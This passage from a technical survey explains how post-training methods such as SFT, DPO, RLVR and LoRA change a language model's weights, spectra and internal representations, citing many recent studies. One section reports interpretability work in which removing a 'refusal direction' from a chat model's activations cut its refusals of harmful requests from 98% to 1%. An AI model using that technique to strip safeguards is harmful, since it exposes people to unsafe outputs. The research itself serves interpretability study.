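Every update is then orthogonal to the old inputs. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) proves that the sum of such steps leaves a layer's outputs for those inputs unchanged. If every layer obeys the constraint, the whole network's outputs for old data also stay the same, because the first layer passes the same input to the second, and so on through the network. In practice, the stored directions leave out a little of the old inputs' energy, so the protection is approximate.

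The method of Saha and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 72.5 per cent on ten image-classification tasks learned in sequence, with no measurable forgetting. A network that learned all ten at once reached 79.6 per cent. The space left for new learning shrinks as tasks accumulate, and after five dissimilar datasets the method had closed 78 per cent of the gradient space. *TRGP* (2022) gives an extreme example in which the inputs of a new task are the old inputs with their signs reversed. The two sets span the same space, so the projection removes the entire gradient and the network learns nothing. Post-training text shares its words and grammar with pretraining text, so a developer who tried to protect everything from pretraining might block nearly all further learning.

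Fang and colleagues protected only the maths reasoning. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrix and trains a small addition built from two thin matrices. Their version forces the addition to lie in the left-over directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on nine datasets, eight of them tests of common sense and one on using software tools, and then retested its maths:

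| | Average accuracy on the new tasks | Average accuracy in maths afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 0.638 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.847 | 0.139 |
| LoRA starting in the left-over directions | 0.836 | 0.550 |
| LoRA held to the left-over directions | 0.846 | 0.632 |

The rule evidently works well enough in a transformer to be useful, and the left-over directions had room for these tasks. Ordinary LoRA did not stay in those directions, and starting there was not enough, because the unconstrained version that began in them lost almost nine points. Part of the collapse under ordinary LoRA may reflect a change in how the model answers, because its accuracy on one set of maths word problems fell from 0.842 to exactly zero. A model that had only become worse at arithmetic would probably still get a few right. Either way, fine-tuning on common sense changed what the model did with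 maths problems, which should not have happened if narrow data naturally limited what a gradient can change.

In *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) trained a small transformer to copy, reverse and sort digits and to do modular addition. The gradients for each task varied along only two to eight directions in weight space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions for different tasks overlapped by 0.11 on average, which is low but far above the overlap of random directions. Another 10,000 steps on one task alone still cut accuracy on the worst-affected other task by 56 to 95 percentage points. One reason may be that the important directions move during training.

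They then resumed training on all the tasks. Within 100 steps, the overlap between one task's directions and those it had at the start of this recovery had fallen to between 0.12 and 0.17. Gradients measured at one checkpoint are therefore of rather little use for predicting where a long run will go. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports more forgetting between tasks whose gradients were further apart, probably because those tasks were also the most dissimilar in its experiments.

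### When small steps make training predictable

If training moves the weights only slightly, one can predict its effects on every input from the model as it was at the start. Let K(x, x′) be the dot product of two gradients, each of which tells how the model's output for one input depends on the weights. A small step on a training input x′ with target y′ then changes the output for x by approximately

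−η × (f(x′) − y′) × K(x, x′)

for a squared loss. K is called the neural tangent kernel. In the two-feature network above, it works out as

K(x, x′) = (Bx · Bx′) + |v|² (x · x′)

where the first term comes from changes in the readout and the second from changes in the features. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) splits the kernel of a language model in the same way. For e₂ and e₁ the kernel is 0.5 + 0, which predicts a change of 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, exactly what happened. For e₁ itself the kernel is 1 + 2, which predicts a change of 0.6, while the real change was 0.64. If the learning rate were 0.5 instead, the formula would predict a change of 3 and the output would actually rise by 4.

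The readout term depends on how the pretrained features overlap. So as long as steps stay small, the base model's representations largely determine which other answers a piece of fine-tuning will change, even when fine-tuning hardly alters the representations themselves.

Malladi and colleagues define kernel behaviour as training in which the change in output is close to what the gradients predict and the gradients stay about the same throughout. They prove that fine-tuning can meet both conditions in a very wide network that is already good at the task. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 14 classification tasks, using 16 or 64 examples per class and phrasing each task as a gap to fill, such as "It was ___" after a film review, with "great" or "terrible" as the possible answers. Eight tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour, but the thresholds were generous. The linear prediction had to recover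 only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the average relative change in the kernel had to stay below 2.

In one of the failures, the model had to classify questions by type, and the prompt was just a colon, which gave little indication of the task. In others, the prompt put the answer word where it made an ungrammatical or unnatural sentence. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the model has to change more when the task does not look like a case of what it learned in pretraining. The kernel could solve a news-classification task, but fine-tuning with Adam on that task did not behave like the kernel, apparently because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large.

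Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested how far the linear approximation holds in Qwen2.5-0.5B by adding random noise to its weights. The linear part of the effect dominated at a noise scale of about 10⁻⁴ per weight. At larger scales, curvature dominated and the random changes damaged the model. On one set of science questions, curvature dominated at every scale they tried. Gradient steps are not random, so these figures do not apply directly to fine-tuning. A full post-training run also uses far more than 64 examples per class, and each small step starts from weights that earlier steps have changed. The kernel account is probably best treated as a description of short, gentle fine-tuning on tasks the base model can nearly do.

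### Learning a new feature while keeping the old ones

In the kernel regime, training reuses existing features, so the theory cannot describe a network that learns a new one. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that fine-tuning can add a feature without disturbing the rest. Each neuron in their network's hidden layer computes the dot product of its weight vector with the input and replaces negative results with zero. The outer layer computes a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. Pretraining has found the right weight vectors for m neurons. One more neuron has a very short weight vector pointing in a random direction, and the new task requires it to learn a specific direction that was absent from pretraining.

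The result depends on training the outer layer much faster than the hidden one. In the limit, the outer weights are always optimal for the current hidden layer. A neuron whose vector has length α then needs an outer weight of order 1/α to make a normal-sized contribution. The gradient on its vector is proportional to that outer weight. A movement of a given size also turns a short vector more than a long one, by another factor of 1/α. The unused neuron therefore turns about 1/α² times as fast as a pretrained neuron of length 1, or 100 times as fast if α is 0.1. It can align with the new direction before the pretrained neurons have moved noticeably.

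Boursier and Flammarion show that this succeeds with high probability when the number of training examples is a constant multiple of the input dimension d, however many features pretraining has supplied. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would take on the order of m × d examples. The proof assumes inputs drawn from a normal distribution, features at right angles to one another, and d at least of order m².

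These inputs cover every direction, so the single-layer rule's limit on what a gradient can change does not explain the result. The old features survive because they change slowly. Features can therefore persist even when the gradient can change the weights in every direction, and their survival does not rule out new features that pretraining did not produce.

The same paper also tests Kumar and colleagues' remedy, which trains the readout first and then the whole network at one rate. In experiments with 20 pretrained neurons, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, this distorted the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, while two-timescale training hardly distorted them. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that the remedy "only delays feature distortion". Their findings probably differ from Kumar and colleagues' because their task needs a feature the network lacks, whereas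 the pretrained features were already nearly sufficient for Kumar and colleagues' image tasks. The outer weights first compensate for the missing feature as well as they can. Once it appears, they have to readjust, and the old features change too.

Language models are much closer to the one-rate case. The published Olmo 3 recipe, for example, gives a single peak learning rate for each stage of post-training. Any protection for old features would therefore have to come from small updates or from a task that requires little new learning.

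## How the training objective limits the change in the weights

Post-training can preserve pretrained features if it changes the weights only slightly. The size of the change depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and the error signal. The error signal differs between objectives: SFT corrects the model at every token, DPO compares two responses, and RLVR scores a response that the model generated.

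### The gradients of SFT, DPO and RLVR

The last layer gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The model exponentiates these scores and divides by their total to get the probabilities. In SFT, the derivative of the loss (the cross-entropy) with respect to a token's score is

p − 1 for the right token, and p for every other token

where p is the probability that the model gave the token in question. If the right token is "Paris" at 0.2 and the model gave "Lyon" 0.3, the derivatives are −0.8 and +0.3. One update raises "Paris" and lowers all the alternatives, the likeliest ones most. Once "Paris" has reached 0.99, its derivative is only −0.01. Most tokens in a typical fine-tuning example are ordinary wording that a base model already predicts well, so they change the weights rather little.

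DPO uses the gradients of the same log-probabilities but weights them differently. Let m be the margin s(preferred) − s(rejected), and let g(y) be the gradient of a response's log-probability divided by its length. The gradient of the DPO loss is then

−β σ(−βm) × [ g(preferred) − g(rejected) ]

At the start of training, the margin is 0 and σ(−βm) is 0.5. With Olmo 3's β of 5, σ(−βm) falls to 0.08 at a margin of 0.5 and to 0.007 at a margin of 1, so a pair has little further effect once the model clearly separates the two responses. But the loss depends only on the margin, so the preferred response can become less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls further.

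In RLVR, the update multiplies the log-probability gradient of every token in a response by that response's advantage. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability p. The right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0. SFT on the right answer pushes its score up by 1 − p. In RLVR, the model has to write the right answer before training can reward it, so the average push is p(1 − p):

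| Probability of the right answer | Push from SFT | Average push from RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 |

SFT pushes hardest on the answers that the model finds least likely, while RLVR hardly affects them.

RLVR also supplies much less information. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, however long the response. If every score in the Olmo 3 run had been pass or fail, its 717,000 responses would have supplied at most 717,000 bits, or about 90 kilobytes. This limit alone doesn't prevent the weights from changing, because chance differences between sampled responses also change them.

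### The best policy under a KL penalty

Many reinforcement learning recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of the stage. For a single prompt, training then looks for the distribution π over responses y that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where r is the reward, the second sum is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

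r(y) − β ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − β + λ = 0

Only the first two terms depend on the response. Solving for π(y) therefore gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other optimum.

Suppose β = 0.5 and a response with a reference probability of 0.1 has a reward of 1, while all other responses have a reward of 0. Its numerator is 0.1 × e² = 0.739 and the others' numerators add up to 0.9, so its new probability is 0.739/1.639, or about 0.45. If its reference probability were 10⁻⁶ instead, its new probability would be only 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. Responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, so training preserves the base model's tendencies among them.

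A weaker penalty limits the change less. With β = 0.05, the exponential factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the probability of the response that started at 10⁻⁶ rises to 0.998. With no penalty, as in Olmo 3, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring responses. A real run may stop long before reaching that optimum, because a response that the model never samples receives no reward.

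DPO builds on the same formula. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β ln Z, and Z cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore fit the model to preferences without a separate reward model. Olmo 3's version also divides by response length, so it matches the formula only loosely. SFT has no reference model, and its optimum reproduces the distribution of the examples, however far that is from the base model's.

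### A theory with three gates

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to derive limits on the model's weights from limits on its outputs. They propose that an RLVR update passes through three "gates". The first limits the update's size, the second steers its direction, and the third determines which changes show up in the stored weights.

The first gate is the KL anchor. Because RLVR reweights responses that the current model produces, one small step should leave the new model close to the current one. Zhu and colleagues approximate the KL divergence that a small weight change Δ causes as ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to each direction in weight space. If a step causes a divergence of at most K, and every direction it uses has a sensitivity of at least μ, then

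length of Δ ≤ √( 2K/μ )

approximately, for small K. With the invented values K = 0.0002 and μ = 0.04, the limit is 0.1. If μ is 0.0004, the limit is 1. The bound is therefore weak when an update uses flat directions, along which the weights can move a long way with little effect on the outputs. Zhu and colleagues consider curvature too expensive to measure in models that write long chains of reasoning, so the theory doesn't supply an actual limit for a real model.

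The paper extends the argument to recipes that use clipping instead of a KL penalty. Clipping is meant to keep the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities within a set range, and the proof assumes that every ratio stays there. But clipping only removes the gradient from a token whose ratio has already left the range, and updates driven by other tokens can still push that ratio further out.

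The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model. A weight matrix stretches some input directions more than others. Its singular value decomposition pairs each input direction (a right singular vector) with an output direction (a left singular vector) and a stretching factor (the singular value). The principal directions are those with the largest singular values. By a theorem of Wedin's, if an update ΔW stretches no vector by more than ‖ΔW‖, the space of the k strongest directions turns by an angle θ with

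sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

where σₖ is the kth singular value. No singular value changes by more than ‖ΔW‖ either. A two-by-two example shows how much the gap between the singular values matters. The matrix starts with its singular values on the diagonal, and the update adds 0.1 to each of the other two entries, so ‖ΔW‖ = 0.1:

| Singular values before | Largest angle the bound allows | Actual turn of the first direction |
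|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 2.9° | 2.9° |
| 10 and 9.9 | 90° | 32° |

The same small update barely turns a well-separated direction but swings one that has a close neighbour.

These bounds hold for any small change to a matrix, including one that SFT makes. They limit how far the principal directions turn in a step but don't determine the step's direction. Zhu and colleagues also claim that the pretrained weights steer RLVR away from principal directions and towards flatter ones. This is a hypothesis based on experiments, although they write in the paper's subtitle that RLVR "provably" learns off the principals.

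The third gate is numerical precision. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits. Near 0.6, neighbouring values are 0.0039 apart, so a stored weight changes only once the accumulated update reaches about 0.002. Near 0.001, about 0.000004 is enough. Zhu and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with a version of Adam, which typically moves a weight by at most about that much per update. A weight of 0.001 would then need about four updates in the same direction to change in storage, and a weight of 0.6 would need about 2,000. One of their main runs made 1,280 updates, so its largest weights could hardly have changed in storage.

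### How many weights change

The theory is partly a response to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared published models before and after each stage of post-training. The paper counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 10⁻⁵. By this measure, 68.5 to 96.0 per cent of weights stayed the same in reinforcement learning (in which the paper includes DPO), compared with only 6 to 15 per cent in SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a base model, 86 per cent stayed the same.

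The changed weights were spread across nearly all the matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the training runs from the start, letting only those weights change. Compared with the original runs, average accuracy rose slightly, from 40.3 to 41.9 per cent with DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 per cent with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also scores intermediate steps. At least 90 per cent of the weights matched those from full training to within 10⁻⁵. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and leaves the rest effectively inert.

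Zhu and colleagues object to the fixed tolerance. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 has changed a lot for its size, but the test counts it as unchanged. They use a relative tolerance instead, which a weight passes only if its stored value is identical before and after. The table shows some of their results:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | SFT, mixed tasks | 2.8% |
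| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, maths | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, mixed tasks (two models) | 38.4% and 36.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT, maths and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, maths (two models) | 79.9% and 79.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, maths | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RLVR, maths | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLVR, maths | 91.7% |

The difference between SFT and RLVR remains after the correction, but the sparsity is partly an artefact of the precision at which weights are stored. Most of it disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which made the tiny updates large enough to register. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which most of the sparsity disappeared under a 32-bit format. Many "unchanged" weights have therefore probably changed by less than the lower-precision format can record. In RLVR, the lowest shares of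 unchanged weights come from training on a broad mixture of tasks, which in one case lasted more than 3,000 steps. The share of changed weights also grew over the course of a single run.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the published models also differ in learning rate, amount of data and number of updates. In Olmo 3, the peak learning rate was 50 times higher in SFT than in RLVR, which on its own would make many more changes visible. SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ might leave far more weights unchanged than the runs in the table did.

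Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would generate anyway. In their experiments, KL penalties and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful responses also produced sparse updates. This is consistent with the cross-entropy gradient shrinking on text to which the model already assigns high probability. It also suggests that the source of the training text matters more than whether the objective is called supervised or reinforcement learning.

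### Which weights and directions change

Zhu and colleagues compared the weights' principal directions before and after training in several models, to see disturbance that a count of changed weights doesn't show. After RLVR, the strongest directions had turned only slightly and the singular values were almost the same. SFT turned the directions considerably more and shifted the singular values further. The most useful comparison is on Qwen3-14B-Base, where separate SFT and RLVR runs started from the same base model and reached similar performance in maths. Rotations were also small in agents trained to search the web or write software, and in models trained with DPO.

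They then identified each matrix's "principal weights" by rebuilding the matrix from only its strongest singular directions and picking the largest entries. RLVR changed these weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often. Rounding could produce the same pattern, because a large weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. When they excluded small principal weights, the overlap with RLVR's changes fell further, as it also would if rounding were the cause.

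An intervention gives somewhat better evidence. Zhu and colleagues repeated RLVR on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B while allowing only some of the weights to change. The accuracies are averages over four sets of maths problems:

| Weights that could change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
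| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst result both times, but it scored just 1.5 points or so below training only the other weights. The KL divergence from the starting model also rose more slowly when only the principal weights were trained. Rounding may have contributed too, since principal weights tend to be large. The principal weights seem useful for reinforcement learning, but less so than the rest.

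The pretrained model has some influence on which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models trained from the same weights with different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights changed in both models by the number changed in at least one. In one layer, the overlap was moderate but above chance, averaging 0.55 to 0.60 depending on the matrix, against an expected 0.37 to 0.47.

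One experiment tested whether the geometry of the pretrained weights determines which weights RLVR changes. It scrambled two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In an attention layer, one can rotate the vectors that the value matrix produces and cancel the rotation by building its reverse into the output matrix, which transforms those vectors next. One can also reorder the attention heads, the layer's parallel units, as long as every matrix follows the new order. After RLVR, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance level in the two scrambled layers and stayed high in the others.

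Zhu and colleagues regard this as strong causal evidence for the second gate. It shows that the positions of the updates depend on how the pretrained weights are arranged, since the architecture and the model's outputs were the same. However, the test compares positions in a matrix, and reordering the heads moves each head's weights to new positions, so some overlap would be lost even if training changed the same heads in the same way. Adam and rounding also treat each entry separately, so a rotation changes their effects. The test therefore doesn't show that curvature is the cause.

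### Coordinated rotation and distortion

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, describe supervised post-training in terms that seem to contradict Zhu and colleagues. They compared base models with two kinds of descendants, those trained on instructions and those trained to imitate the long reasoning of a stronger model. For each weight matrix W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold the left and right singular vectors and Σ the singular values, they found that post-training gives approximately

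W_post ≈ (UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

Here α is a single scaling factor and Q is a rotation applied to both sets of singular vectors. If this description is right, SFT keeps the shape of the spectrum, but Zhu and colleagues report that SFT distorts it.

The scaling is very even. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the average factor was 0.90 or 0.91 for all seven types of matrix. In the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, it was above 0.99. Between two base models with different pretraining data, the averages ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, and the factors varied much more within each type. The exception was in the four reasoning models, where the singular values of the attention output matrix grew by 36 to 41 per cent.

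He and Cao tested the scaling by replacing a post-trained model's singular values with rescaled ones from its base model. The instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion weights went from 85.1 to 85.6 per cent on a set of school maths problems and from 65.5 to 61.7 on harder ones. Singular values from the differently pretrained model reduced both scores to zero. Evidently, post-training preserves the pretrained singular values, apart from their scale, well enough for the model to work with them. He and Cao interpret the scaling as a change of temperature, which controls how sharply attention concentrates. If the query and key matrices both shrink to 0.9 of their size, the attention scores they produce shrink to 0.81 of theirs. Weight decay could also shrink the matrices uniformly by this much if training ran for long enough.

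The shared rotation needs more careful interpretation. When He and Cao put the base model's right singular vectors back into the attention matrices but kept the new left ones, accuracy fell to zero on every test. Applying the left vectors' rotation to the right vectors restored the two maths scores to 84.5 and 66.2 per cent. In other models and layers the repair worked less well, and one model collapsed. They conclude that the rotation carries the core semantic information learned in post-training.

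The two-by-two example suggests a less dramatic explanation, which is that combining new left singular vectors with old right ones can destroy a matrix that training barely altered. With singular values of 10 and 9.9, the small update turns the left and right singular vectors together by 32 degrees, but the matrix's output hardly changes. The input (1, 0) used to go to (10, 0) and now goes to (10, 0.1), less than 1 degree away. Combining the new left vectors with the old right ones would send it to about (8.6, 5.3), 32 degrees from the original output. The large weight matrices of language models have many closely spaced singular values, so small updates should rotate the corresponding left and right singular vectors together.

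Other observations by He and Cao fit this reading. Most singular vectors remain closest to their old counterparts. Those with the largest singular values, which tend to be better separated, rotate least. The three reinforcement learning models they examined showed the same coordinated pattern even more clearly, as one would expect if their updates were smaller.

The two sets of measurements are therefore compatible. Zhu and colleagues measured how far the space of the strongest directions turned, while He and Cao measured whether the left and right vectors turned together. Zhu and colleagues' drift score also counts uniform rescaling as a change. If every singular value shrinks by 10 per cent, the score is 0.1, even though the spectrum keeps its shape. Both teams studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. A 36 per cent increase in that model's attention output matrix would count as a large drift.

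The two papers' broader conclusions do conflict. He and Cao call the effects of supervised and reinforcement learning on the weights essentially identical, but rotations can share a pattern and still differ in size. Zhu and colleagues say the two methods operate in disjoint regimes, although much of the difference could come from learning rates and training data. The safest conclusion is that both kinds of post-training usually preserve much of the pretrained structure and that RLVR, with its usual settings, changes it less.

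### Why small adapters suffice for much reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning needs only a modest change to the weights, training a small number of values might be enough to make it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) tests this by freezing each matrix and training only a small addition to it, called an adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192 and can add only one pair of input and output directions. Zhu and colleagues cite a report by Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which even rank-1 adapters matched full training in reinforcement learning.

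One explanation is that the rewards carry little information. A model with 32 layers and four such matrices in each would have about a million adjustable numbers in its rank-1 adapters. The Olmo 3 run supplied at most 717,000 bits if its scores were pass or fail, so even these adapters should be able to store them. Zhu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They argue that useful RLVR updates barely alter the spectrum and that a small adapter can approximate them, "at least in the short run".

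An update can have full rank and still be concentrated in a few directions, because rank counts every singular value above zero, however small. For example, an update with one singular value of 1 and 4,095 of 0.001 has full rank, but the first direction holds 99.6 per cent of its squared size. The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured had 99.2 to 99.8 per cent of the maximum possible rank, which does not rule out such concentration. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked at the sizes of the singular values in models that process both images and text. In the middle and later layers, reinforcement learning updates were concentrated in fewer dominant directions than those from the preceding supervised stage.

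Zhu and colleagues also tested PiSSA, a variant of low-rank adaptation that trains the principal directions and freezes the rest. If RLVR avoids those directions, PiSSA should have no advantage. Over 200 steps, with adapters of rank 8, 32 and 64, PiSSA did no better than ordinary low-rank adaptation and often collapsed at higher learning rates. This supports their account, although one would also expect adjusting the most influential parts of a matrix at a high learning rate to cause instability under any objective.

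A task's intrinsic dimension is a related measure of how many adjustable numbers the task requires. To find it, researchers confine training to a random subspace of the weights and look for the smallest number of dimensions that still reaches a chosen share of full performance. A low intrinsic dimension shows that a small change is sufficient, but ordinary training may still make a larger one. Developers who want a small change can choose an adapter, since training all the weights doesn't guarantee one.

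### From small weight changes to small behavioural changes

The bounds in Zhu and colleagues' theory apply to a single step, but a run has hundreds or thousands. Suppose each step alone would cause a KL divergence of 10⁻⁶. Divergence grows with the square of the distance moved, so 1,000 steps in the same direction would produce a divergence of about 1. If the steps pointed in unrelated directions, the total would be about 0.001. In one of Zhu and colleagues' runs without a penalty, the divergence from the starting model rose steadily throughout training.

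A penalty against a fixed reference model limits the total divergence from that model, but only on the prompts that the developer trains on, and usually as an average. An average divergence of 0.001 could mean that every response has shifted very slightly, or that one prompt in 10,000 has shifted by 10. A change in the weights that hardly affects maths answers may strongly affect conversations about medicine, and a penalty computed on maths prompts would not measure that effect.

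Even a small divergence on a prompt can change what the model does. Suppose the model's first word in response to a request is "Sorry" with probability 0.51 and "Sure" with probability 0.49. If training swaps the two probabilities, the KL divergence at that token is only 0.0008. A program that always picks the most probable token will now start with "Sure", and the rest of the response is likely to follow from it.

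Representations can change even when most weights don't. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left 81.4 per cent of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model, but that still means about 1.5 billion weights changed. It also matters which layers the changed weights are in. When Li, Li and Zhou froze the middle or late layers during reinforcement learning, most of the improvement in visual reasoning disappeared, while freezing the early layers had a much weaker effect.

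Large weight changes can have no effect on a model's behavior. In the rotation test, Zhu and colleagues changed nearly every entry of the value and output matrices in two layers, far more than RLVR would have changed, and the model's answers stayed the same.

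## What post-training changes in the model's activations

Weight changes are a poor guide to what a model computes, so researchers also run the same text through a base model and its post-trained version and compare the activations at matching layers and token positions. The activations usually remain similar enough to compare directly because post-training starts from the base model's weights.

### Four ways to compare two checkpoints

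Researchers can train a probe on one model's activations and apply it unchanged to the other's. If the probe still works, the property varies along roughly the same direction in both models. But a linear probe tests only one direction out of thousands. In the earlier example of Paris and Rome, training could shrink the distance between the cities from 4 to 0.4, and the old truth probe would still classify every sentence correctly. A probe for an easy property can also score perfectly on both models even if the direction has turned somewhat.

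Feature dictionaries cover many more directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few entries, or features, from a large dictionary. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on a base model could also reconstruct the activations of its chat version, which suggests that the two models share most of their features. But a dictionary built from the base model has no entries for new features, so they can only show up as reconstruction error. A crosscoder, the kind of shared dictionary that Bayazit and colleagues used, can include entries specific to the chat model, but its training objective may make shared features look new.

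In model stitching, researchers join the lower layers of either the base or the post-trained checkpoint to the upper layers of the other and pass the activations across unchanged. If a hybrid with the base model's lower layers behaves like the base model, the difference in behavior between the checkpoints probably depends on those layers. But nobody trained the hybrid as a whole, so it may behave unlike either checkpoint.

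Activation patching runs one model with its own weights but replaces its activations at chosen token positions in one layer with the other model's. This shows which positions carry a difference between the models at that layer. It doesn't show where the difference arose, because lower layers may already have moved information from earlier positions to later ones.

### Facts, truth and refusal

Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with its Instruct version and with a version post-trained with SFT only. To locate factual knowledge, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While the model judged the false statement, they replaced one activation vector at a time with the matching vector from the true statement and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Replacing vectors at the city, the country and the last token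 had the largest effect.

The resulting maps were nearly the same before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. These correlations overstate the agreement a little, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing, and the many places that are zero in both maps count as matches. In some datasets, the largest difference at a single place was half the full scale.

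Du and colleagues also patched activations between the base and post-trained models. The post-trained models could nearly always use the base model's activations, but the base models often couldn't use the post-trained models' activations. They conclude that the old representations of facts still work after post-training, but that post-training also develops new ones.

Post-training changed the truth direction very little. Du and colleagues computed this direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They trained probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. The base model's probe scored between 2.3 percentage points worse and 3.8 points better than the Instruct model's own probe on the Instruct model's activations. Adding the base model's truth direction to the Instruct model's activations flipped its answers about as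 well as adding its own direction did. This is stronger evidence than the probe scores because it shows that the later layers still respond to the base model's direction.

Refusal was different. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in each model by comparing its activations for harmful and harmless requests. They then removed each direction from the Instruct model's activations for 100 harmful requests and added it for 100 harmless ones, counting stock phrases such as "I can't" as refusals:

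| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No direction (unchanged model) | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model and pointed a different way from the post-trained models' directions. But this direction may be a poor estimate, because the base model refused only 21 per cent of harmful requests, and removing the direction cut that only to 17 per cent. Adding it to the SFT model made that model refuse 85 per cent of harmless requests, so the direction does transfer in some cases. Du and colleagues also cite a report by Kissane and colleagues, who transferred a refusal direction from an Instruct model to its base model. Post-training may therefore have strengthened and redirected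 a tendency to refuse that the base model already had.

Post-trained models also differ from base models in confidence, the probability they give to the token they choose. One candidate explanation was a group of "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which make the probabilities more or less extreme without changing their order. Du and colleagues found largely the same entropy neurons in base and post-trained models, with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain the difference.

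### Features that only the chat model has

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for features that post-training had added to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They trained crosscoders on the middle-layer activations of the base and chat versions. Each feature has one strength, which depends on the text and is shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model. They called a feature "chat-only" if its direction in the base model was less than about a fifth as long as its direction in the chat model. With the standard training objective, 3,176 features met this test.

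Most of them turned out to be artefacts. To keep descriptions short, the standard objective adds a penalty for each feature:

f × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

If a feature matters less in the base model than in the chat model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero even though the base model has the feature. The penalty is also no lower for a shared feature than for separate base-only and chat-only features. For example, a shared feature with strength 1 and directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Splitting it in two gives 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2.

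Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by rescaling each chat-only direction to fit the base model's activations as well as possible. If a feature belongs only to the chat model, its best scale for the base model should be close to zero compared with that for the chat model. Most of the 3,176 features failed this test. The team also found 109 pairs in which a "chat-only" and a "base-only" feature pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features were active mainly on different texts, so the two models seem to encode some concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

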